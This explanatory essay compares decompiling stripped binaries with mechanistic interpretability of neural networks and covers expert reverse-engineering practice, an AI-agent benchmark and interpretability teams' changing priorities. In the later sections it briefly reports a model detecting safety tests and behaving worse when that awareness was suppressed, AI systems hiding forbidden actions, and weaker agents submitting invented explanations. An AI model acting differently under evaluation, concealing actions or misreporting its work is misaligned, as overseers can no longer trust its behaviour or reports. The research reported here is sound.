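# Binary reverse engineering and decompilation compared with neural network interpretability

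## What compilation removes, and why networks are compared to binaries

Reverse engineering, in computing, means working out what a program does without its source code. Security researchers do it to study malware, look for exploitable flaws and audit software whose maker will not or cannot explain it. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from the numbers inside it. Its practitioners have compared this to reverse engineering since at least 2021, and some regard a trained network as literally a kind of compiled program. Judging that idea requires knowing what a compiler does to a program and what training does to a network.

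### From source code to a stripped binary

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, using names, comments for other programmers, and constructs such as loops and conditions. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Each instruction is a few bytes that encode one small step, such as adding two numbers, copying a number somewhere else, or jumping to a different instruction if the last result was zero. The processor keeps these numbers in memory, a long row of numbered bytes, or in registers, a small set of slots inside the processor itself. The binary is the file of instructions and data that the compiler produces and the user receives.

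*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists what compilation removes. Comments disappear, and so do many of the names of variables (the values a program works on) and functions (blocks of code that other code can call). Much of the type information, which tells a reader whether a value is a count, a letter or a date, is also lost. Loops and if-then conditions become jumps. A customer record with a name and a balance may survive only as arithmetic on addresses, such as "fetch the four bytes that begin eight bytes after this point", and nothing in the instruction marks those four bytes as money.

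Optimisation, the part of compiling that makes programs faster, also rewrites the logic. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, Godbolt (2025) gave a compiler four functions that add two numbers in deliberately silly ways, including one that uses a loop and one that calls itself. For an ARM processor, the compiler turned all four into the same single instruction, `add w0, w1, w0`, which puts the sum of two registers into one of them. In a companion post, *When compilers surprise you*, he compiled a loop that adds up the whole numbers below some value v. The compiler Clang replaced the loop with six arithmetic instructions that compute the standard formula for this sum, v(v − 1)/2, in a rearranged form. Godbolt needed several lines of algebra to recognise the formula, even though he had written the source code.

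So a reader of the binary can tell that a function adds, but not which of the four versions the programmer wrote. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), call compilation many-to-one for this reason. Decompilation reconstructs source-like code from machine instructions. It aims to produce a readable program that behaves the same way, but it does not in general recover the original source.

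A binary keeps the program's behaviour, and in some respects records it better than the source does. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues, 2005), short for "What You See Is Not What You eXecute", gives the example of a login program whose source includes a line that overwrites the user's password with zeros before releasing the memory. A compiler may delete that line because nothing later uses the zeros, which leaves the password exposed. A 2002 security review of Windows found a similar flaw, which reading the source would not have revealed. The paper also describes a C function that tests a variable before anything has given it a value. From the source, the function might return 1 or 2. In the version that Microsoft's compiler produces, the instruction that makes room for the variable happens to put a 5 there, so the function always returns 1.

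Some names do survive compilation. Binaries can carry a symbol table, which lists functions and global variables with their addresses, and a compiler option adds debugging information that links instructions to lines of source. Software makers commonly remove both before shipping, leaving a stripped binary. The usual tool on Linux is `strip`, which "discards all symbols", according to the manual Debian distributes. *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on decompiling with language models, shows the effect on what looks like database code. Function names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` let a reader guess the purpose at once, but after stripping, the reader sees placeholders such as `sub_FFB80`, which record only an address. When Kohli and colleagues ran language-model decompilers on 45,000 test samples, stripping mainly made the output less readable, while aggressive optimisation, which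 removes structure, lowered performance more generally.

Static analysis examines a compiled program without running it, and can in principle cover every possible input at once. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records or changes its internal state, which gives precise answers but only about the inputs the analyst tried.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network also turns inputs into outputs by a fixed procedure. Almost everything specific to one network is in its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The rest is the architecture, the plan for which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. Many networks share the same architecture.

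Language models are the most familiar case today. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them, and a final step converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Nelson Elhage, then an engineer on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the whole procedure as ordinary code in *Transformers for software engineers*. He used the dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, which has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

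Each layer has a part called attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a part made up of neurons, 49,152 of them per layer in GPT-3. What one neuron does is nearly trivial. If x is the current vector, the neuron computes

a = f(r · x)

and then adds a × s to x. Here r and s are lists of weights. The product r · x multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight and sums the results. The function f is a simple bend, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The number a is the neuron's activation, and researchers use the word activations for all the intermediate numbers that a network computes on a particular input. The weights stay the same from one input to the next; the activations change each time. As with binaries, a researcher can work statically, from the weights alone, or dynamically, by feeding in text and recording or altering the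 activations.

Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs in their review of deep learning. The training program runs the network on an example and measures the error. For a language model, the error is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. The program then calculates, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the cycle with new examples. Nobody decides what a given neuron is for, so a network never had names like those removed from a stripped binary.

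The word "feature" is harder to define. Roughly, a feature is a unit of meaning that the network represents, such as "this is a car" or "this noun is plural". Many researchers take it to be a direction in the activations, which means a fixed weighted sum such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. The sum measures how strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of a network's representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. This definition assumes that such units exist, and it allows for features that mean nothing to humans.

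### Olah's table

Researchers developed the comparison to binaries over about eighteen months. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared a vision network's weights to compiled instructions and its neurons to registers or variables. They pointed out that researchers can read every weight and activation, which neuroscientists cannot do in a brain, and that the difficulty is working out what the values represent. They proposed labeling each neuron with a computer-generated image of what excites it, and regarded these images as automatic variable names. That December, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to language models and likened their aim to turning complicated binaries back into readable source code.

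Chris Olah's short, informal essay from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives the fullest statement of the analogy. Olah contributed to both earlier papers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits him as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks. Olah calls the analogy "quite a deep" one and sets it out as a list of pairs, which appear here with the reason for each.

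| Ordinary program | Neural network | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | The activity: recovering a readable account of the computation |
| Binary | Weights | The specific content, different for every program or network |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture | The general machinery that carries the content out |
| Memory, or program state | Activations of a layer | Values that change as the computation runs |
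| Variable, or a location in memory | Neuron, or feature direction | A piece of that state with a meaning of its own |

*Transformers for software engineers* instead compares layers to instructions and weights to operands, the numbers that instructions act on. This pairing better fits the fact that a network like GPT-3 runs the same layers in the same order whatever the input, whereas the instructions in a binary can jump, so different inputs take different routes through the code. The choice of pairing matters little to Olah's argument, which depends mostly on the last two rows of the table.

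### Why short descriptions matter

A neural network has too many possible inputs for anyone to learn what it does by writing down its output for each one. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. It usually raises the question of how a program can learn a function over so large a space from a limited number of examples. Olah asks the matching question of how a person can understand such a function.

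Some researchers avoid this problem by studying tiny networks with few inputs. Others explain one input at a time, as with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. A third approach is to consider only realistic inputs, which are a small fraction of the possible ones. Olah put a lot of work into this idea before giving it up. He argues that an arbitrary object could enter the frame of any photograph from any side and the result would still be realistic, so even realistic inputs vary in an enormous number of ways.

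Reverse engineers of ordinary software face input spaces that are just as impossible to test exhaustively, but they can read the code, which is a short description of the program's behaviour. Godbolt's `add` instruction, for example, takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and one line describes what it does with all of them.

A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, and 175 billion is a tiny number compared with 10^47. But a finite description may not be intelligible, and Olah includes the condition "if we can somehow understand them". He supports the assumption that people can with the example of compiled operating systems, which are also very large and which people have often managed to understand eventually. The precedent is encouraging, but unlike a network, an operating system starts as source code that its programmers had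 to be able to read.

A weight specifies only how strongly one activation affects another, so understanding it requires knowing what those activations represent, just as understanding a line of code such as `y = x + 5` requires knowing what x and y stand for. But a layer's activations form a vector with thousands of entries, so the curse of dimensionality returns. Programmers have the same problem with memory, and they solve it by dividing memory into variables that they can think about one at a time. Olah concludes that interpretability must likewise divide activations into independently understandable pieces, and that this is arguably the central task of the field. He ranks it above finding modules because he thinks a program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables "seems terrifying".

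One can skip the step in special cases. Elhage and colleagues studied small language models that have attention but no neurons. They could rewrite a one-layer model of this type entirely in terms of its inputs and outputs, as tables showing which token tends to follow which and how an earlier token shifts those odds. They had much less success with the neuron layers that ordinary language models also contain.

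For those ordinary models, the comparison depends on whether the pieces exist. Olah introduces the idea that a network works on independent, interpretable features as an assumption ("Let's assume for a moment"), but he gives a reason to expect such features to line up with neurons. Processors have instructions that act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep one thing in each byte. Similarly, the function f acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural places to keep one thing. This is called a privileged basis. The evidence on neurons is mixed, as Olah acknowledges. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated things; Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons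 by giving them overlapping directions. If it is right, the pieces exist but are hard to find. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions the more basic assumption that networks break down into features in this way.

The analogy seems weakest on whether a network has variables to find. An analyst who looks for variables in a binary compiled from C knows that they existed because a programmer declared them, whereas nobody declared any for a network. Olah makes a good case that fully understanding a network would require such units, but it does not follow that training produces them.

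Three practical questions follow, and they arise in nearly every task that reverse engineers and interpretability researchers share. The first is whether the units of meaning are neurons, directions or something else. The second is how to check an explanation, given that a plausible name for a variable or a neuron may be wrong. The third is how much expert time and computation the work takes. Olah warned readers who hope for a short explanation that interpreting a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

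## How analysts choose what to read, and how much they need to understand

Reverse engineers rarely read a whole program, because reading compiled code is slow. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin et al., 2019) cites an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common malware questions about decompiled snippets of fewer than 150 lines. A commercial program can be thousands of times longer. An analyst begins with a question, such as whether a malformed file could crash the program, and looks for the small part of the code relevant to it. Interpretability researchers also have to choose what to examine in a network, and since late 2025 two leading teams have publicly changed their minds about how much they need to understand.

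### How experts narrow a program down

Votipka and colleagues asked 16 reverse engineers to pick a program they had recently analysed and repeat the analysis over a shared screen while explaining their decisions. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, although the original work had taken from several hours to weeks. Most of what the researchers saw fits a process with three phases. In the overview, the analyst forms a broad picture of what the program does. In sub-component scanning, the analyst uses that picture to rank functions and reviews only the most promising ones in detail, which produces specific guesses and questions. In focused experimentation, the analyst settles these by running the program or reading a passage closely. The answers raise new questions, so the last two phases repeat until the analyst has reached their goal. The participants mostly used static analysis in the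 first two phases and dynamic analysis in the third.

Experienced analysts save time by recognising what the paper calls beacons, patterns that suggest what code does before anyone has read it line by line. A function that requests a secure random number and then does a lot of bit shifting is probably doing cryptography. A call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, may indicate a security flaw, so the analyst checks whether a user can get text of unlimited length to that call.

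The participants already knew how their analyses had ended, which may have made the process look tidier than it was. With 16 interviews, the study also cannot show how common each habit is or whether it helps. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this in *RE-Mind*. They built a website that imitates a disassembler, the tool that displays a binary's instructions, and gave 39 novices and 33 experts two unfamiliar programs to work out. The site showed each function as a control-flow graph, a diagram of its straight-line blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. It blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record which block a person was reading and for how long. They collected 16,325 minutes of activity, an average of nearly four hours per participant.

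The experts visited fewer blocks than the novices, and on average they abandoned 22% of those blocks in under two seconds. Novices tended to return to the same code several times, while experts learned more from the first visit. Novices were also more likely to explore "horizontally" (roughly, moving between functions at the same level of the program), whereas experts more often followed the code down into the functions it calls. Mantovani and colleagues compare this to chess, where a strong player considers only a few of the possible moves. The blurring makes quick glances around the screen impossible, and the site had no decompiler or debugger, so the exact figures probably would not carry over to ordinary work. But the blurring alone seems unlikely to have made experts better at deciding what to ignore.

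### Shortcuts and landmarks

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked the reverse engineer Itay Yona how experts approach a program, and published his notes as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona said that experts rarely aim to turn the entire program back into source code, which Nanda had pictured as the goal, and that doing so would be "a massive waste of time".

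Yona's main advice is to look for shortcuts. An expert starts with strong expectations about how a given kind of program is likely to work, makes an educated guess, and then looks for just enough evidence to narrow it down. Newcomers tend to trace every value as it moves through memory, while experts ask what the code is for. Experts also think about the code in C, as the original programmer probably did, because much of the detail in the machine code comes from the compiler or the operating system. They do need to know how registers and loops work, but Yona says the common mistake is to learn these details and never move on to the broader view.

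One of his examples is a program that opens images. It has to decompress them, which involves multiplying many fractional numbers, and this is unusual elsewhere in a program. If the code that handles image files calls a large block full of such multiplications, that block is very likely the decompressor. The call alone would be weak evidence, but with the unusual arithmetic it is enough for the analyst to label the block and move on.

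Yona also described how an analyst might find the code that checks a serial number in Photoshop. A wrong number makes the program show a pop-up, which Windows programs create through a standard function, `MessageBoxA`. The analyst uses a debugger to set a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, on every call to that function, and then types a wrong number. The breakpoint that triggers identifies the relevant call. The analyst then follows the call stack, a list of the functions waiting for the current one to finish, back to the code that rejected the number.

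This kind of search depends on conditions that networks mostly lack. The pop-up function has a fixed, documented name, and the program calls it from that place only when the number is wrong. A model like GPT-3 runs all its layers on every input, so a researcher who paused at a layer would not learn whether it mattered. Yona also noted that software stores things like images in standard ways, so an analyst can usually guess how a program represents its inputs, whereas working out how a network represents them takes a lot of effort.

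Even in software, it can be hard to tell whether a line of inquiry is about to produce results. Yona maps the possible ways in, picks the most promising and estimates how long it should take. When that time runs out, he switches to the next most promising one, even if he still has ideas for the first. He is willing to return to the first later. He described this as a personal system that other reverse engineers may not share.

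Florian Magin, who had worked on automated reverse engineering for three years, replied that this account leaves out the tools. The main ones, IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja, start with an automatic analysis that can take hours on a large binary. They map the jumps within functions, track how data moves, work out probable types and produce something close to C. These steps took decades of research and engineering, and Magin doubts that manual reverse engineering would be feasible without them. An expert can read from the top down because the software has already built the higher-level views and lets the reader switch back to the instructions when something looks wrong. Yona agreed that the graphs were important and suggested that interpretability might need an equivalent of IDA, though he questioned whether the graphs had really required decades of tools.

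### AI agents on the same programs

Software that chooses for itself what to read has improved greatly. Mantovani and colleagues recall that Mayhem, which had won a US government contest for automatic hacking systems, came last against human teams at the DEF CON security conference in 2016, even though the organisers had simplified the challenges to suit it. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and decide their own next steps.

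Their experiment reuses material from a study by Basque and colleagues, who asked 48 people to reverse engineer two programs to find out how well humans work with language models. Doria and colleagues cite the study as evidence that working with a language model improves performance. Basque and colleagues also recorded what each participant did in IDA and scored their written explanations on seven points of understanding per program. They divided each score by the time taken to get an "understanding rate", which was significantly higher for self-described experts than for novices. 39 of the 48 participants said the tasks were moderately or strongly representative of real software.

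One program, RPC, is a server with its own protocol. To solve it, an analyst has to notice that the server generates passwords from the current time. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager with a weakness in how it derives its keys. Doria and colleagues gave nine models the same two programs, access to IDA Pro through 61 tools, and a short prompt without advice on strategy. Like the people, the models could examine the programs but not run them. Each model made five attempts per program, and another model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations. Its grades matched the consensus of three human graders on 94.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

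| Analyst | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| People: top 10 by understanding rate | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| People: middle 28 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| People: bottom 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
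| Llama 3.3 70B Turbo | 0.0 | 2.0 |

An ordinary significance test cannot show that an agent is as good as a person, because a failure to find a difference may only mean there is too little data. Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a deficit larger than a chosen tolerance, here one point. They tried to reject the hypothesis that D ≤ −1, where D is the agents' average score minus that of the top ten people.

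For the three models that the paper classes as "frontier" (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), D was −0.43 on Secrets, and the lower end of the confidence interval was −0.92, so the group passed. On RPC, D was −1.50 with a lower end of −2.21, so the group failed, largely because of Gemini. Individually, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, and none of the other six did. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

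The result is impressive but covers only two small programs. Their source code was public before some of the models finished training, and the authors say they cannot rule out that the models had seen it. The "top" people are those with the best ratio of score to time, so a slow participant who understood everything could have been left out. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic already have newer models than those tested.

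Many of the weaker models failed before they had read much code. In 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the model made at most two meaningful tool calls and then submitted a full, mostly invented explanation. When Doria and colleagues put all the decompiled code into the prompt, so that the models did not have to search for it, the average score across the nine models rose by 2.09 points on RPC and 0.84 on Secrets. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, went from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC. The frontier models did not improve significantly. Choosing what to read was therefore a large part of the difficulty for the weaker models, at least on RPC.

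#### Greedy fetching

The three successful models jumped around the programs much more often than people did. Doria and colleagues counted a move as a jump if it went between functions at different depths of the program and neither function called the other. On RPC, jumps made up 82% of the models' moves and 7% of the top ten people's moves. On Secrets, the figures were 74% and 31%.

People also returned more often to functions they had already viewed. In the median session by a top performer on RPC, 86% of function views were repeats, or about seven views of each function opened. For the agents, the figure was 8%, or just over one view each. The paper calls the agents' strategy greedy fetching, in which an agent collects new code from across the program and reasons about everything it has collected. The samples are small, with three models and ten people, but the differences in jumping and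 revisiting are large and statistically significant on both programs.

Agents can work this way because the code they have read stays in their context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. The most successful agents never renamed a function or left a comment, although the tools allowed both. People often did, presumably because they cannot keep a whole program in their heads. This difference in memory may also help reconcile the study with Mantovani's finding that experts revisit code less than novices. Both experts and novices had to manage a limited memory, and the experts seem to have done it better.

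The agents opened fewer functions when the code was easier to understand. Doria and colleagues altered IDA to return a function's original source code instead of the decompiled version. The share of functions that the three models opened fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, and the models understood the programs just as well.

To find out how far greedy fetching could scale, the authors decompiled 4,000 real programs and libraries from Windows and Linux and counted the tokens. The full decompiled code exceeded a million-token window for 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications. Disassembly, the plain list of instructions, took up about twice as much space. Even when the code fits in the window, a model may not understand all of it.

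The two test programs barely test Yona's central skill. The agents and the top human participants all opened around 90% of the functions, which is practical in a small exercise but not in a program as large as Photoshop. Doria and colleagues conclude that agents will need better ways to select code and to keep notes on what they have learned.

### How much of a network to reverse engineer

Nanda's notes suggest a way to apply Yona's advice to networks. Researchers would study small networks in depth, learn what common mechanisms look like, and then search large networks for the same patterns, treating a match as a clue rather than proof. He thought the field was still mostly building intuitions through detailed work.

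By the time of his July 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had given up hope that such work would fully reverse engineer AI models. The interview's summary suggests a more modest target of picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time and relying on other safety techniques to fill the gaps. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that his team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

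They gave several reasons. Progress on the ambitious goal had disappointed them, both in their own work and in other people's. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. More capable models had also made it possible to study new questions. They now test their work on what they call proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have a measurable result. One such task is to discover a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or detecting or adjusting a single direction in its activations, and turning to more complex or new methods only once those have failed.

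The post's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at detecting tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model classifies a situation as a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Like the search for the serial-number check, this experiment answered a specific question without explaining most of the system.

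The DeepMind team also regretted spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The team had judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activations and how few features they used. It improved those results without learning what a given error meant for understanding the model. It learned more by testing the prediction that detectors built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

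A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar shift. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team's main aim used to be "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science on how models think and generalise.

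Part of the reason is that models may be getting harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey points out that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking". They resemble the work of a malware analyst investigating a break-in, who has one event to explain and can ignore whatever did not contribute to it.

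#### The case for full ambition

Nanda and his co-authors say they cannot rule out success at more ambitious goals with more time and investment, and that they are not asking others to stop. Some readers still thought the change was a mistake. One commented on the post that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by asking how they will be useful. This reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that people who expect such work to reduce the risks from AI should generally favour it.

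*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more practical objection. The pragmatic approach compares work on a model's internals, which takes a lot of resources, with easier methods that only look at the model's outputs. The projects that continue will therefore be those that do well in this comparison, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This seems a real danger, though the sparse autoencoder episode shows that researchers without an external test can also spend a long time improving the wrong metric.

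Yona's account gives the ambitious side a better argument than either of these. Experts can skip most of a program because the people who designed the processor, the compiler and the common libraries already understand them fully. Interpretability researchers have much less settled knowledge to rely on, so they have less reason to trust a pattern that looks familiar. Studying whole mechanisms in detail is one way to build that knowledge. It may also be more feasible than it looked in 2025, if Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is right that most individual neurons have one main function.

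Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had rejected the ambitious programme earlier in 2025 in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had produced little insight into how models behave. In their view, a network is a complex system, like the weather, which people understand better by studying large-scale patterns than by building up from the smallest parts. They also doubted that an explanation of an enormous model could be short enough for a person to grasp. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course openly, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the AI safety community for letting one approach dominate for so long.

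The DeepMind post replies in part that incomplete knowledge of a model's internals has already been useful, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The objection about length also applies to large programs, which no one person understands in full. Reverse engineers can still work on them because a program divides into functions that they can study a few at a time. It is still unclear how far a trained network divides in the same way.

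## Turning machine code back into readable code

A decompiler works in stages, each building on the results of the one before. The function below is small enough to follow through all of them. It goes through a list of customers and adds up the debts of those with a negative balance.

```c
struct customer { char *name; int balance; };

int total_debt(struct customer *c, int n) {
    int total = 0;
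    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (c[i].balance < 0)
            total -= c[i].balance;
    return total;
}
```

On x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop computers, the address of a name takes eight bytes and a balance takes four, and the compiler pads each record to 16 bytes. It could translate the function into these eleven instructions:

```
401000  31 c0         xor  eax, eax       ; total = 0
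401002  85 f6         test esi, esi       ; look at n
401004  7e 11         jle  401017         ; zero or less: finish
401006  8b 57 08      mov  edx, [rdi+8]   ; fetch a balance
401009  85 d2         test edx, edx       ; look at it
40100b  79 02         jns  40100f         ; not negative: skip
40100d  29 d0         sub  eax, edx       ; total -= balance
40100f  48 83 c7 10   add  rdi, 16        ; next customer
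401013  ff ce         dec  esi            ; one fewer to go
401015  75 ef         jne  401006         ; repeat until none left
401017  c3            ret
```

The first column gives addresses and the second gives the bytes. The notes on the right are only there to help the reader, since a stripped binary has nothing like them. The compiled version no longer has the counter `i`. It moves the address in `rdi` forward by one record on each pass through the loop and counts `n`, in `esi`, down to zero.

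### From bytes to a control-flow graph

The first stage, loading, reads the file's header to find which parts belong at which memory addresses and where execution starts. The decompiler then has to tell instructions from data. Cifuentes and Gough (1995) point out in *Decompilation of Binary Programs* that nothing in the bytes distinguishes the two. No method can get this right for every possible program. Because x86 instructions vary in length, the starting point also matters. A disassembler that began one byte late in the example's loop, at 401007, would read two valid instructions that aren't in the program, `push rdi` and then `or [rbp+0x290279d2], al`.

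Disassemblers use two basic methods. Linear sweep starts at the beginning of a code region and decodes one instruction after another. It misses very little, but it mistakes any data the compiler placed among the instructions for code. Recursive descent starts at the program's entry point and follows the jumps and calls, so it decodes only what the program appears able to reach. It can't follow a jump or call whose destination the program computes while running.

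Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested both methods on 3,788 binaries in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly*. On Linux, the linear-sweep tool objdump was accurate: on average, at least 99.9% of the instructions it reported were real. On Windows, the figure fell to 84% for the worst binaries. Strict recursive descent missed 49% of the code on average. Many practical tools therefore start with recursive descent and fill the gaps by guessing, for example by searching for byte patterns that commonly open a function. This search increased coverage by about 32%, but its results aren't guaranteed to be correct.

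The tool also has to find where each function begins. Many functions open with `push rbp` and `mov rbp, rsp`, which prepare space for local variables. The example does not, so a tool would need another clue, such as a call to 401000 elsewhere in the program. On 64-bit Linux, compilers add a table that lets a program back out of each function after an error. When Pang and colleagues stopped Ghidra from using this table, the share of instructions it found in programs compiled at a standard optimisation level fell from 95% to 81%. They tested a 2019 version, so current figures may be better.

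Once the tool has identified the instructions, it divides each function into blocks and connects them to form the control-flow graph. The example has five blocks: the opening test, the fetch and comparison, the subtraction, the step to the next customer, and the return. One connection runs backwards, from the step to the fetch, which indicates a loop.

Graphs often contain errors at indirect jumps, whose destination is not written in the instruction. Compilers use these jumps for `switch` statements, which choose between many cases. They put the possible destinations in a jump table and use the value being tested to select one. The tool has to work backwards from the jump to find where the table starts and how long it is. If it fails, some or all of the cases disappear from the decompiled function. An analyst may notice that a function stops abruptly at a jump to a register, or that plausible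 code nearby belongs to no function. The analyst can then enter the destinations by hand.

### From registers to variables

Next, the decompiler translates the instructions into an intermediate language that does not depend on the processor, a step called lifting. Hex-Rays, the decompiler sold with IDA Pro, uses a language called microcode, and Ghidra uses P-code, as Abusabha and Hwang (2026) note in their survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*. Lifting spells out side effects that assembly leaves implicit. For example, `dec esi` subtracts one from the register `esi` and sets a one-bit flag if the result is zero, and `jne` reads that flag.

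Data-flow analysis finds which instruction produces each value and which instructions use it. This lets the decompiler remove the flags and most of the registers. In the example, `test esi, esi` and `jle` merge into the condition "if n is at most 0". Cifuentes and Gough work through a longer case, in which seven steps copy a number from the register `di`, divide it by 10 and put the remainder in `si`. Nothing uses the quotient, so the decompiler deletes the step that computes it. It then replaces each register used only once with the expression it holds, until only `si = di % 10` remains.

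Types are harder to recover. The instruction at 401006 reads four bytes, and `jns` checks whether the result is negative, so a signed 32-bit integer is a good guess for the balance. The offset of 8 and the repeated step of 16 suggest an array of records. But this function never touches the first eight bytes of a record, so it doesn't show that they hold the address of a name. A function that printed the names would show this. *Idioms* (2025) describes a language-model decompiler that predicts code and types together. The paper reports that showing the model other functions from the same program helps it recover the types of such records.

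### Restoring loops and conditions

The decompiler now turns the graph into C statements by repeatedly replacing familiar shapes with single nodes, a process that *No More Gotos* (2015) illustrates with a small `while` loop. In the total-debt function, the comparison and the subtraction it can skip have the shape of an if-then statement. Together with the step to the next customer, they form a sequence that jumps back to its own start, which is a do-while loop. The opening test can skip the whole loop, so it becomes another if-then. The result would look something like this:

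```c
int sub_401000(long a1, int a2)
{
    int v3 = 0;
    if (a2 > 0) {
        do {
            int v4 = *(int *)(a1 + 8);
            if (v4 < 0)
                v3 -= v4;
            a1 += 16;
            --a2;
        } while (a2 != 0);
    }
    return v3;
}
```

This version returns the same total as the original. The decompiler inferred that the function takes two inputs because it reads `rdi` and `esi` before writing to them, and Linux programs pass the first two arguments in those registers. The names and the definition of the record are lost, and the output treats `a1` as a plain number although it is an address. Some decompilers would combine the test and the do-while loop into a single `while` loop, but nothing shows that the programmer counted upwards with `i`.

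The analyst supplies the missing names and types. For example, an analyst who suspects that `a1` points to customer records can define a 16-byte record with a field at offset 8, and the tool will then display that field's name in place of the address arithmetic.

### Typical errors

*A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) compares 235 decompiled functions with their source code and sorts the more than one thousand problems found into 52 categories. In the opening example, a short function fills in a record and returns nothing, but the decompiled version returns the record's address. An analyst can detect this kind of error by checking the callers, none of which would use the returned value. Wrong types tend to show up as awkward conversions and raw offsets, like `*(int *)(a1 + 8)` above.

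To avoid the overhead of a call, a compiler may inline a short function, which means copying its body into each place that uses it. The analyst then sees similar unexplained code in several functions, with no call to connect them. Signatures of known library code can help. Abusabha and Hwang also describe learned tools that recognise inlined library functions, though one becomes less accurate when the compiler has inlined several functions in the same place.

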